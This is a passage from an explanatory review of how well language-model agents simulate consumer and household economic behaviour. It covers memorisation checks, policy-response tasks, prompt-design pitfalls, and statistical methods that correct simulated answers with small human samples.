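The surveys are public, so the models' training data might include the answers. Huang and colleagues set aside all data released after 16 February 2026, when most of the models' training data had ended, and found no large or consistent drop in accuracy on the numerical tasks. They also found no clear drop on 454 answers released from July 2026, after Fable 5.1's training data ended, but that is only about 50 answers per task, too few to rule out a modest decline. Some surveys also publish their data nine months or more after the interviews, so a model's training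 data could show how the economy had turned out without including any household's answers. Still, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the models' advantage over the no-change forecast.

### Rebates and stimulus payments

Two of the tasks use real payments, the American tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. The prompt gives the household's spending history and the amount it received. In one example, a widow who received a $300 rebate spent $4,643 that quarter, up from $4,046. In another, a woman who received $600 of stimulus money spent $3,802, down from $4,994, though she had also received $600 the quarter before.

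Neither example shows what the payment did, because a household's spending can change by more than that from one quarter to the next. These ordinary changes also affect the scores. In these two tasks, the no-change forecast repeats last quarter's spending, so a model can beat it by predicting that unusually high spending will fall, even if it cannot predict how people use a rebate. Fable 5.1's error was 13.6% lower than the no-change forecast's across the policy and shock tasks, which is encouraging but does not show that the model can predict the effect of a payment.

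In a sharper test, a researcher would ask the model to predict the same household's spending with and without the payment. The researcher could then compare the difference with an estimate from similar real households that received the money at different times.

### What people do with a lasting rise in income

One task isolates the response to income. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks people how they would divide the gain from a permanent 10% rise in household income between spending or donating, saving or investing, and paying off debt. The median household would spend or donate 5% of the gain. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 astra predicted 30 to 40%.

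The simplest textbook theory predicts an even larger share, because a household that expects its income to stay higher can afford to spend most of the gain every year. The models' answers therefore fall between the theory's prediction and what people say.

This conclusion has two caveats. People were describing what they would do, and they might spend more after a real pay rise. Simulating a whole economy also requires the average, which can be far above the median. If six households in ten would spend 5% of the gain and the other four would spend half of it, the median is 5% but the average is 23%.

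The survey also asks about a permanent 10% fall in income. One respondent, a 36-year-old whose household earned between $30,000 and $40,000, would spend 1% of a gain but cover 70% of a loss by spending less. If many people answer like this, a single estimate of how household spending responds to a change in income can't be used for both a tax cut and a tax rise.

Huang and colleagues found that the models overestimated households' reported responses most on the policy and shock tasks. The models may also react too strongly because the prompt draws attention to the income change, as the simulated grocery shoppers did when the prompt mentioned a rival's price. Nobody has tested this explanation with household data.

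### One answer for everybody

Other tasks ask for a category, such as whether an unemployed person will have a job next month. On these tasks, the leading models predicted the most common outcome too often. In one, about half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the models predicted this for 94 to 100% of them. The models also failed to identify any of the workers who stopped looking for work. GPT-6 astra gave the most common answer for every person on five of the nine category tasks.

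"Still unemployed" may be the best guess for any single worker, but adding up those guesses overstates how many people stay unemployed. If half of unemployed workers left unemployment each month, about 12 of every 100 would remain after three months. With the models' predictions, at least 83 would. Asking for probabilities, as the clothing simulation described earlier did, might avoid this, because giving each of 100 workers a 50% chance of leaving unemployment predicts that about 50 will leave.

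The models made the opposite mistake with beliefs, predicting change too readily. When a survey asked people for probabilities, such as the chance that they would move house within a year, 27% of the answers exactly repeated the person's previous report. None of the models beat the no-change forecast on these tasks.

### Spending plans from 2016 to 2023

A model could be wrong about individual households and still follow changes in the country as a whole. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* using the same New York Fed survey, which asks roughly 1,100 household heads how they expect their spending to change over the next year. They gave four models each respondent's characteristics, recent economic data and the answers from the previous round, then compared the average forecast with the average human answer over time.

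The correlation was 0.84 for GPT-5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −0.12 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models fail to adjust to economic conditions, which is accurate for Claude 3.5 Haiku but overstates the problem for GPT-5.

The models did much worse within income groups. When Liu and colleagues compared people in each group with the matching agents, the average correlation was negative for all four models, including −0.23 for GPT-5. It is odd that the models followed the whole population so well but did badly within the groups that make it up. Small samples within groups may partly explain this.

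The agents' answers also varied much less than people's and clustered around a few values, as the digital twins' did. Liu and colleagues averaged five draws for each respondent, which would narrow the spread a little further.

Liu and colleagues added the survey date to the prompt to look for memorised data. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation with people from 0.00 to 0.36 for the period before its training data ended in September 2021. For the later period, the correlation was −0.45 without the date and −0.39 with it. The date seems to have helped the model recall what had happened. GPT-5's overall score barely changed, but its training data probably covers the whole survey period, so they could not tell whether it was reasoning or remembering.

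GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall correlation of 0.36 without dates also overstates its ability to predict spending. The correlation was zero before the cutoff and negative after it, so the positive overall figure must reflect a shift between the two periods. Prices rose quickly after 2021, and a model given a higher inflation rate in its prompt can raise its spending forecast without tracking any other change in how people behave.

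### Saving for retirement

Saving is also a choice about when to spend. Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, asked five models to act as a middle-aged adult in urban China planning for two periods of equal length, work and retirement. The adult starts with 141,598 units in savings and will receive 958,190 while working and 244,104 in retirement. Money saved for retirement grows by 48.6%, or 2% a year for 20 years.

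In the first version, the prompt gave a utility function in which each extra unit of spending adds less than the last, and spending in retirement counts for 0.818 as much as spending now. The best plan then satisfies

retirement spending / working-life spending = √(0.818 × 1.486) ≈ 1.10

Retirement income of 244,104 is worth about 164,000 in today's money (244,104 / 1.486), so the total budget is about 1,264,000. The best plan is to spend about 726,000 while working and 800,000 in retirement. Hao and Xie ran each model 16 times.

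| Model | Answers within 5% of the best plan | Average error | Average gap from the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 31.4% | 30.7% |

Llama's errors came mostly from leaving money unspent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to spend too little. These are 2024 models, and newer reasoning models would easily solve the same calculus exercise.

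The second version removed the utility function and had the models choose based on "gut feeling." They generally left even more money unspent. Every explanation mentioned balancing the two periods. Thirteen of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16 answers cited the Chinese tradition of thrift, and three of Gemini 1.5 Pro's expressed concern that the interest rate might change or be a scam.

In the textbook problem, money that is never spent is wasted. Real people die with savings, some by choice and some because they cannot know how long they will live, so the models' caution might be realistic. Hao and Xie took the income figures from a Chinese household survey but did not compare the models' plans with what the households saved. They call the behaviour human-like because the models' explanations mention familiar motives for saving, which is weak evidence.

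Newer models seem to lean towards life-cycle theory when giving advice. In this theory, people save and borrow to keep their living standards steady. According to a research summary from MIT Sloan, advice from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash would move most survey respondents closer to the theory. As with shopping agents, giving good advice is a different task from predicting behaviour.

### Economies made of simulated households

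Some researchers have simulated whole economies with such agents. In *EconAgent* (2023), language-model households decide each month how much to work and spend, and the simulation calculates figures such as unemployment and inflation from their choices. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents based on American census statistics choose how much to work while another agent proposes income taxes. If the simulated workers cut their hours more than real workers would when taxes rise, the proposed taxes will be too low.

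Hao and Xie used their five models to simulate a tax on interest. They assigned DeepSeek-V3 to the most educated households, Llama 3.1 405B to the least educated and the other three to the groups in between, partly based on how well each had solved the saving problem. But a model that makes arithmetic mistakes may not make the same mistakes as a person who left school early.

As the tax rose, the simulated households tended to save less, and those run by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o changed most sharply. The standard formula with its usual settings predicts almost no change. Hao and Xie had to change its curvature substantially to match the agents more closely, and they suggest that standard models may understate how people respond to taxes. The agents could equally be overreacting to a tax that the prompt mentions, and without data on real savers there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

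These errors can grow when one agent's spending becomes another's income. Suppose a lasting tax cut gives households $100 a month and they spend a share m of any extra income. If all of that spending becomes income for other households, which spend the same share, total extra spending is $100 × m / (1 − m) a month. That is about $5 if m is 5%, $30 if m is 23%, as in the invented example, and $54 if m is 35%, the middle of the models' range. Real economies have taxes and imports that weaken this feedback, but a simulation could still greatly overstate the tax cut's effect.

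Liu and colleagues ran EconAgent with GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the agents real economic data each month from April 2020 to December 2021, and compared the simulated unemployment rate with the actual American rate. The correlation was −0.36, so the simulated rate tended to rise when the real one fell. They then prompted the agents with a chain of economic causes, such as higher interest rates making it harder to borrow, tailored to each agent's income and other characteristics. The correlation rose to about 0.4, which is still weak, and the 21 months tested were unusual.

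A model that forecasts spending well may not respond sensibly to policy. *S²-MAS* (2026) simulated each household twice from September to December, with and without a policy that raised its income. One of its trained models had predicted individual households' annual spending relatively well, but in the simulation it spent less when its income rose. The researchers found this mistake only by comparing the two simulations of the same household, a comparison that forecasting scores do not include.

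## Which errors of method can create or hide a regularity?

A regularity can appear in simulated choices because the model recognises the economic principle being tested, or because the researcher listed the cheapest product first. It can disappear because the agents respond to the order of the options instead of their prices. Collecting thousands of answers corrects none of these problems and makes the result look more certain than it is. An earlier section covered a related error, in which changing a price also changes what the model assumes about the shop.

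### Recalling a known result

A model may give the expected answer only because it recognises the question, and the answer alone doesn't show whether this happened. This is a concern for famous experiments as much as for tests of the law of demand.

One way to check for memorised answers is to change the question so that they no longer fit. Horton and colleagues did this by translating and rewriting the price-gouging question for GPT-4. In one rewritten version, a bakery raises the price of a loaf from $15 to $20 on the morning before a holiday. In another, a shop charges more for sunscreen just before a heatwave. The ratings kept the same political order even in the "adversarial" scenarios, which GPT-4 had written to draw different answers.

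This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had simply memorized the answers to the snow-shovel question, but it is weak evidence against broader kinds of recall. GPT-4 wrote the adversarial scenarios and answered them, and the scenarios kept the original format. Ordinary writing also contains the idea that people on the left dislike such price rises, so a model could apply it to bread as easily as to shovels.

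Horton and colleagues compare two students of game theory, one who has memorised the solution to a famous game and one who has learned what a solution is and can work it out for new games. They think language models are often like the second student, and they don't regard this as a fault, since applying a theory is useful if the theory is right. In a demand study, though, a learned rule is harder to detect than a memorised answer. A model that has learned that people buy less when prices rise will apply the rule to every product, however the researcher words the prompt. The researcher has to test something the rule leaves open, such as whether demand for cola falls faster than demand for baking soda as prices rise, and compare the answer with human data.

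A more informative check runs four versions of the task. The prompt either names the effect under study or does not, and it uses either the textbook products and numbers or invented ones with the same structure. An effect that appears only when the prompt names it is probably a response to the label. One that appears with the textbook details but not with the invented ones is probably memorised. The best evidence is an effect that appears without the name and with invented details, although a general rule could still produce it.

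Earlier results show why both changes matter. In the grocery experiment, five models gave a human-like demand curve only when the prompt described the study. In the sharing game, most models offered far less money once the researchers rewrote the game as a currency trade.

### Measuring what the model already knows

Prior knowledge is an advantage when the aim is to forecast. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure it by the amount of human data it could replace. They gave GPT-4 personas built from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, and asked it to predict each person's hourly wage and whether the person owned a home, drank or smoked. They then trained two standard statistical methods on real answers from samples of increasing size. The model's equivalent sample size is the smallest sample with which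 a method does at least as well as the model:

N* = min{N : e_N ≤ e_model}

e_model is the language model's average error, and e_N is the method's average error after training on N people. To estimate e_N, the researchers split the survey respondents into blocks of N, trained the method on each block, tested it on everyone else, and averaged the results. The table gives the smallest sample sizes consistent with the data at 95% confidence, with a range where the two methods differ.

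| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean squared error) | 17 to 20 people |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 person |

GPT-4 was wrong about as often on smoking as on home ownership, yet its knowledge was equivalent to data from hundreds of people on home ownership and possibly from only one person on smoking. The likely reason is that few people smoke. If 13% did, a rule that predicted one randomly chosen person's answer for everybody would be wrong 23% of the time on average (0.87 × 13% + 0.13 × 87%). An error rate therefore means little without the error rate of a simple rule for comparison.

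GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised these answers, because its training data ended in April 2023 and the survey wave came out in October 2024. The comparison of household forecasts before and after a cutoff date relied on the same idea. A date check can't rule out the use of general knowledge, such as that married people in their fifties often own homes, but a forecaster wants the model to have that knowledge.

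Gao and colleagues show how to extend the measure from facts about people, such as who owns a home, to how people respond to a price. If a coin toss decides whether each shopper sees a price of $4 or $5, the researcher can score a purchase at $5 as +2, a purchase at $4 as −2, and no purchase as 0. If 60% buy at $4 and 40% at $5, the average score is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, which equals the effect of the higher price on the share who buy. The researcher can therefore check a model's predicted effect for each kind of shopper, even though no shopper saw both prices. Gao and colleagues don't apply this method to an experiment.

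### List prices in place of willingness to pay

When asked for the most a shopper would pay, a model may give the market price instead, because web pages are full of list prices and people rarely write down their maximum. Brand and colleagues raise this worry about their own early tests, in which they described a product without a price, asked for the customer's maximum, and repeated each question 1,000 times. The median answer was $1,000 for a Surface Laptop 3 (close to its market price), $15 for a glass of wine in a restaurant, and $2.50 for a soda. The model's answers were also lower for a soda in a supermarket than in a restaurant, and higher for a bottle of wine than for a glass.

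The amounts agents say they would pay look sensible, but a table of shop and restaurant prices would follow the same pattern. Most people's willingness to pay should differ from the list price, because buyers would often have paid more and non-buyers would have paid less. If one shopper in ten buys a laptop at $1,000, the median willingness to pay is below $1,000, perhaps far below, since a median of $1,000 implies that half would buy at that price. If the agents' answers also cluster around the list price, the resulting demand curve drops steeply just above it, and that drop reflects the seller's pricing decision.

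This is one reason Brand and colleagues began using conjoint questions to value features, since product pages and reviews seldom state what fluoride or a brand name is worth. Conjoint questions give less protection when a feature's value can be worked out from published prices. If a manufacturer sells the same laptop with two sizes of storage, for example, a model could have learned the value of the extra storage from the price list.

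A researcher can check whether a model's stated maximum prices merely repeat normal prices by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, what each product normally costs. If the two prices match for product after product, the maximums are suspect. A stronger test uses goods whose list price is a poor guide to demand, such as a product that sold badly until the shop halved its price. With either test, only human answers or real sales can show what people would pay.

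### Counting draws as people

Extra draws help little when the model's average answer is wrong. In an invented example, 40% of real shoppers would buy a product at $5, but the model's true average is 55%. The table shows how the typical total error changes as the number of draws grows. This error is the square root of the sum of the squared 15-point bias and the squared sampling error.

| Draws | 95% interval around the model's answer | Typical total error |
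|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% | 15.8 points |
| 1,000 | 52% to 58% | 15.1 points |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% | 15.0 points |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 makes the interval ten times narrower but hardly changes the error. None of the three intervals contains the true 40%. A survey of 11 randomly chosen shoppers would have a typical error of 14.8 points, slightly smaller than the error from 10,000 draws. The laptop projector described earlier is a real example of the same problem.

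Varying the prompt helps, but the effective sample can still be much smaller than the number of answers. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of a question and draws 100 answers to each, and half of the variation in the answers comes from the wording. The standard formula for grouped data puts the effective number of independent answers at 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. Horton and colleagues made a similar correction in their hiring simulation, which collected 5,159 answers from 43 models. They clustered standard errors by model, so the precision depended mainly on the 43 models. The result shows how far the models agree with one another, but the models are not a sample of people.

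The other mistake is to treat the spread of a model's answers as the spread of answers in a population. Horton and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a random number generator more than an average. In their example, a model trained on random numbers between 0 and 1 reported by millions of people would return any number in that range about equally often, and would not keep answering 0.5. That may be true of a model trained only to imitate text, but finished models often behave differently, as the many identical answers in the price-gouging simulation showed.

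Wang and colleagues compared how much the answers of four models and of humans varied in games about sharing, cooperation and risk, with five decisions in all. For each decision, they divided the standard deviation of the answers by the width of the permitted range, then averaged over the five. The result was 0.231 for humans, 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.218 for Llama 3.1 8B. When GPT-4o had to divide $100 with another player, it gave away $50 in all 100 runs.

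Llama's answers varied nearly as much as human answers, but the answers themselves were not humanlike. Wang and colleagues ran the Turing test described earlier on these games, and Llama failed it on two of the five decisions, while GPT-4o passed on all five. A model that always gave the most common human answer would never lose a comparison, so passing the test doesn't show whether a model reproduces the variety in human answers.

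Raising a model's temperature doesn't simulate a population, in which people reliably want different things. When Chen and colleagues raised it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average estimated preferences stayed the same and the spread of some estimates grew. That spread is noise around a single set of preferences. A researcher who needs a population has to introduce the differences through personas or data.

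### Order and answer format

The order of the options can create a regularity. Suppose a model picks the first item on every list, as several small models nearly always did in the hotel-booking experiment. If the researcher lists the rooms from cheapest to most expensive, the model will appear to choose on price alone.

The order of options can also hide a regularity. Suppose a model takes the first option without comparing prices in 80% of draws and compares them in the other 20%. In the draws where it compares prices, the share choosing Colgate falls from 60% to 40% when Colgate's price rises. If Colgate is always listed first, the overall share falls only from 92% to 88%. Listing each brand first in half of the draws, as Brand and colleagues did, brings the shares to a more plausible 52% and 48%, but the fall is still 4 percentage points instead of 20. Balancing the order removes the first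 brand's advantage but doesn't restore the missing response to price. Researchers can find the problem by reporting the shares separately for each position, and should not estimate elasticities from a model that mostly follows the order.

The answer format also affects results. When Brand and colleagues asked for "an amount in dollars", they received only whole dollars, but when they asked for dollars and cents, they received finer amounts. Rounding to whole dollars hardly affects the measured value of a laptop, but it could hide the value of a feature worth 40 cents. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with a list of 21 options in their games, the average decision changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. They suggest that a list may prompt the model to draw on similar questions in its training text or let it infer the purpose of the experiment.

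### Unusable answers

A model may refuse to choose, ignore the required format or spend more points than it has. One refusal in an earlier study included the phrase "not capable of making decisions on my own". In the budget experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about twice as many unusable answers at a temperature of 1 as at 0.5, and the researchers analysed only the usable ones.

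Dropping unusable answers is harmless if they occur at random. If they become more common as the price rises, dropping them changes the demand curve. Suppose that 60 of 100 simulated shoppers buy at $2 and the other 40 decline. At $6, 30 buy, 50 decline and 20 give no usable answer. The share who buy is 37.5% of the usable answers, but among all 100 shoppers it could be from 30% to 50%, depending on what the missing 20 would have done. The price rise may therefore have cut that share by 10 to 30 percentage points. Drawing new answers until 100 are usable has the same effect and also hides how many were unusable.

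Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments with language models and found that only four reported the proportion of unusable answers. Such answers have become less common in simple tasks. In the budget experiment they repeated in 2025, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B gave no unusable answers, and Llama 3.1 8B gave them in only one run. In their largest laptop study, Brand and colleagues could use 99.7% of the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers should still report the proportion at each price, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate at the prices that matter.

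### Choosing the prompt after seeing the result

Trying another prompt costs almost nothing, so a researcher can keep rewording the question until the answer looks right and then report only that version. Horton and colleagues call this prompt hacking, after p-hacking, which means trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. If each prompt has a one in ten chance of landing close to the human figure by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 prompts lands close is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

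Brand and colleagues' valuations of fluoride ranged from $1.00 to $3.40 depending on the method, so a researcher's choice of method can change the result substantially. They reported all of the valuations. If a paper reported only the $3.40, readers would not know that other methods gave lower values.

Horton and colleagues propose two remedies. Researchers can show their results under many variations of the prompt that they only partly control, such as machine translations, and they can publish all their code. Others can then run the prompts the researcher kept, but they can't see the ones the researcher discarded. To address this problem, researchers can choose a prompt on one set of human answers and test it on another, as Horton and colleagues did with their mixture of personas.

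### Models that no longer exist

Once developers withdraw a model, nobody can repeat the experiments run on it. The GPT-3 results that Horton and colleagues first published are now in an appendix. Researchers can't rerun the toothpaste conjoint on text-davinci-003 to check whether the close match on fluoride would hold if the wording changed slightly. When a newer model gives a different value, they can't tell whether the models differ or the first result was fragile.

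Horton and colleagues have made their experiments easy to repeat on whatever model is current. Repeating them shows whether a finding carries over to new models, which is often more useful than an exact replication, but it can't reproduce the original experiment. Researchers can do that with an open-weight model, because they can keep the file. With a commercial model, the best substitute is to record its exact version name and publish every raw answer, so that others can at least redo the analysis.

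### Seven rules for the design

The 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed differed in nearly every setting. For example, three used a temperature of 0 and five used 1. Wang and colleagues propose seven rules, based on their own tests and the conventions of experimental economics.

| Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Use the default temperature and fix the random seed, the number that sets the sequence of random choices | Temperatures from 0 to 1 made no difference to consistency, and a fixed seed helps others repeat the run |
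| Leave out personas unless the research question needs them | Their effects varied by task and type of persona |
| Describe the usual payment scheme | The task stays comparable with experiments on people |
| Include examples and comprehension questions, above all in complex tasks | Human subjects get them too |
| Ask several questions one at a time in a single conversation | Small models became less consistent when they answered all at once |
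| Let the model answer freely where possible | Lists of options changed its choices |
| Report the proportion of unusable answers | It is a measure of how well the model performed |

The rules aim mainly to make experiments on models comparable with each other and with experiments on people, and they don't guarantee a good forecast. Two of them need care in a study of shoppers. Leaving out personas makes sense when the model itself is the subject. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that a model given a demographic identity tends to answer like an outsider describing the group, perhaps because writers seldom state their own age or race, so most mentions of a group come from other people. But a simulated population of shoppers needs variety, and in the money-splitting games, personas with stated motives brought the models' choices closer to people's.

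Asking an agent questions one after another in a single conversation resembles a laboratory session, where a person remembers the earlier rounds. This suits a budget experiment, which tests whether one subject's choices are consistent with each other. In a pricing experiment, though, an agent that has just seen the same toothpaste at $3 and now sees it at $5 can easily guess what the study is about. Horton and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of status quo bias by asking each agent each version of the question in a separate conversation. The agent had no memory of the other versions, so the researchers could compare its answers directly, which they could not have done with people.

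## Can human data correct the simulated answers?

A small sample of human answers can remove the average error from a large set of simulated ones, even when the model is badly biased. But the researcher still has to collect the human answers, and the simulated ones may add little. In tests on two large American surveys, adding language models' answers improved precision about as much as interviewing 3% more people.

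### Adding the average gap

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its 100,000 customers would buy a new toothpaste at $4. It simulates every customer, and 60% of the simulated customers buy. It also asks 200 real customers, chosen at random. The simulation had 62% of those 200 buying, but only 41% say they would. The company adds this gap of −21 points to the full simulation:

corrected share = simulated share for everyone + (human share − simulated share) in the matched sample

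= 60% + (41% − 62%) = 39%

The sum is equivalent to 41% + (60% − 62%). The simulated purchase rate is 2 points higher for the 200 customers than for customers in general, so the correction lowers the human figure from 41% to 39%. The model's general overestimation cancels out, because adding 10 points to every simulated answer would raise the 60% and the 62% equally and leave the result unchanged.

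Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces it to an estimator that survey researchers used long before language models. The method works only if the human sample represents the same population as the simulation. It also cannot correct errors in the human answers, so if people tell a survey that they would buy a toothpaste and then don't buy it, the corrected figure is still too high.

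### When the simulation improves on the human data

Let Y be a person's real answer, f the simulated answer for that person, n the number of people in the human sample and N the number of simulated customers. The variances, which measure how much each estimate would change from one sample to another, are

human sample alone: Var(Y) / n

corrected simulation: Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

With 100,000 simulated customers, the first term of the second formula is close to zero. The correction therefore improves on the human sample alone only if the gap between real and simulated answers varies less from person to person than the real answers do.

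In the toothpaste example, each answer is yes or no, so a simulated answer either matches the person's or doesn't. The table shows how many human answers alone would give the same precision.

| Simulated answers that differ from the person's | Worth of the 200 answers, simulation unscaled | Worth of the 200 answers, simulation scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 235 | 296 |
| 35% | 158 | 230 |
| 52% (no relation to the person's answer) | 101 | 200 |

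The unscaled correction breaks even when 29% of the answers differ, and above that rate the company would do better to ignore the simulation. In the 40-product pricing survey described earlier, GPT-5.4 nano got about 43% of individual purchase decisions wrong when it read a person's whole record. At that rate, the unscaled correction would almost always do harm.

Scaling means multiplying the simulated answers by a number below 1 before applying the formula. In the first row the best number is 0.58, which gives 41% + 0.58 × (60% − 62%) = 39.8%. If the simulated answers don't help predict the human ones, the best scale is zero, which leaves the human average unchanged. With the best scale, a sample of n people gives an estimate as precise as n / (1 − R²) people would give without the simulation, where R² is the share of the variation in human answers that the simulated answers explain. An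 R² of 0.1 is equivalent to having 11% more people, and an R² of 0.4 to having 67% more. The researcher has to estimate the scale from the same human answers, so a very small sample will not get the full benefit.

Wei and Zhu measured the gain on 83 questions from two surveys, one on opinions and one on health, using census records of more than three million people as the larger group. They compared language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with conventional statistical learners trained on earlier waves of the surveys. For average answers, the gain from the conventional learners was equivalent to adding 12.2% more respondents on health and 7.5% more on opinions. The best language-model results were equivalent to adding 2.6% and 2.8%, respectively. The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so the best language-model gain there was equivalent to about 100 extra interviews.

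The gains were usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages. This is discouraging for demand studies, because the effect of a price is a difference between groups that saw different prices.

Language models compared more favorably with conventional learners when training data were scarce. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional learner reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A company with a new product and a few hundred survey answers is closer to the 100-person case.

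### Counting the simulation as extra respondents

Another approach treats the simulation as a few more people in the sample. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, say that a simulation is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. The researcher then takes a weighted average:

pooled share = (n × human share + r × simulated share) / (n + r)

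On 961 questions from older surveys, the best of sixteen models, Claude Fable 5.2, was as informative as 23 respondents. If a simulation of that quality estimated a share at 60% and a survey of 200 people put it at 41%, the pooled share would be 43%. Pooling moves the estimate towards the simulation because it adds some of the simulation's bias to reduce sampling noise. The correction in the first example instead moved the estimate down to 39%.

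The two methods suit different sample sizes. Pooling adds about 23 respondents whether the survey has 50 people or 2,000, so it helps small surveys most. The correction adds 2.8% of the sample, which is little more than one person in a survey of 50. But r is an average over many questions. For the best model, the worst tenth of questions produced half of the squared error, and a company with one question cannot tell whether its question is in that tenth.

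Adding answers from more models hardly helps, because the models make the same mistakes. All sixteen models together were worth 25 respondents, while the best model alone was worth 23. Real answers to other questions help much more. On a weekly American opinion poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents, and adding twelve other models raised this by 1.5. Putting the real results of three other questions from the same poll into its prompt raised it by 7, and putting in half of the poll raised it by 19.

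For subgroups, such as one age group or party, the same model was worth 27 members of the group on its own and 163 when the prompt included the result for the whole population. This suggests that researchers could study customer segments, which personas handle badly, by surveying the whole market and then asking the model how one segment differs. The method may not work as well for willingness to pay, because Bang and colleagues tested opinions, and models may know more about how groups differ in opinions.

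### Correcting a conjoint study

A conjoint study needs a different correction because the researcher wants the coefficients of a choice model, which give willingness to pay, rather than a single average. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, use a small human sample to learn how to translate simulated choices into human ones.

In an invented example, people choose Colgate 55% of the time when their simulated counterpart chooses it, and 30% of the time when the counterpart chooses Crest. The researcher counts each new simulated choice of Colgate as 0.55 of a Colgate purchase and each new choice of Crest as 0.30. If the model chooses Colgate in 80% of new questions, the translated Colgate share is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%. In the real method, the 55% and 30% rates would also depend on the products' prices and features, and the researcher fits the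 usual logit model to the translated choices.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang tested this on a survey about Covid-19 vaccines and report that it reduced the human data needed by 24.9 to 79.8%. They also mixed 50 human answers with up to 1,000 uncorrected ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The error stayed large, and for most models it grew as they added more simulated answers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, applied the same idea to a large private survey in which people chose between four online shops with different delivery terms and one physical shop. Four of the seven researchers work at Amazon. For one randomly chosen product, the team used human answers from only 10% of the respondents and kept the rest to check the result. Adding translated choices from Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the average percentage error of the demand coefficients by 16.6 percentage points,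 compared with using the 10% alone.

They stress that the model's untranslated choices, used alone, increased the error, but only by 0.11 points, so the raw simulation was about as accurate as the 10% sample. Mixing untranslated answers with the human ones lowered the error by 8.4 points, the opposite of the vaccine result. Whether the shortcut does harm evidently depends on the product and the model, and the researcher needs human data to find out.

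### A delivery experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tried to replace most of a field experiment. An online retailer had added new features to its fast delivery options in some regions of the United States but not others. The share of orders using same-day delivery fell by 0.60 percentage points in the regions with the new features. The researchers created more than 17,000 personas from customer records and had a language model choose delivery options for them in 906 regions, with and without the new features.

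The uncorrected simulation got the direction right but showed a fall of 3.5 points, almost six times too large. Telling the model the usual delivery shares for each area turned this into a rise of 0.04 points, probably because one option accounted for 97% of choices and the model chose it almost every time.

The researchers next used human results from 10% of the regions to correct the simulation in the rest. One method gave each simulated choice a weight, based on the persona and the order, so that the weighted choices matched the real regional shares. The other used a single model to predict human choices from the persona, the order and the simulated answer.

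| Source of the estimate | Change in same-day share, percentage points |
|---|---|
| People, all regions | −0.60 ± 0.08 |
| People, the 10% of regions used for correction | −0.57 ± 0.27 |
| Simulation of the other regions, weighted choices | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Simulation of the other regions, direct prediction | −0.39 ± 0.09 |

The weighted result is close to the true effect, but so was the human result from a tenth of the regions. The simulation seems to add precision, since the margin shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10. That margin deserves caution, because direct prediction (last row) had an equally narrow one and missed the true effect by more than twice that amount. Both corrected figures also lie within the range allowed by the human data, so the retailer could not have used the human result to decide which correction to trust.

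To calculate the margins, Zhang and colleagues redrew the personas and regions 20 times and retrained the correction each time. They acknowledge that this captures the error from sampling but not the error from choosing the wrong kind of correction. The basic formula in the first example is safer here because it stays right on average however poor the simulation is. Zhang and colleagues leave applying that kind of correction to their experiment for future work.

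Correcting from the first days of the experiment worked less well than correcting from a few regions. After one day, the human data showed a fall of 0.17 points and the corrected simulation a fall of 0.24, still far from the final result of 0.60. The 2026 conference version of *Agentic Economic Modeling* gives the corrected figure a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.26, which excludes the final result. Another version sensibly omits the interval, because nobody can redraw the first day of an experiment. The effect changed over the following weeks, and a correction trained on one day had no information about that change.

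### Fitting personas to sales

Sales records can also be used to calibrate a simulation. In the clothing study described earlier, Huang and Wang weighted their personas, including one that never buys, to fit H&M's past sales. They needed the weights because GPT-5-mini's purchase probabilities were far too high. For one persona and one pair of jeans, the probability fell from 95% at $11.99 to 64% at $19.99.

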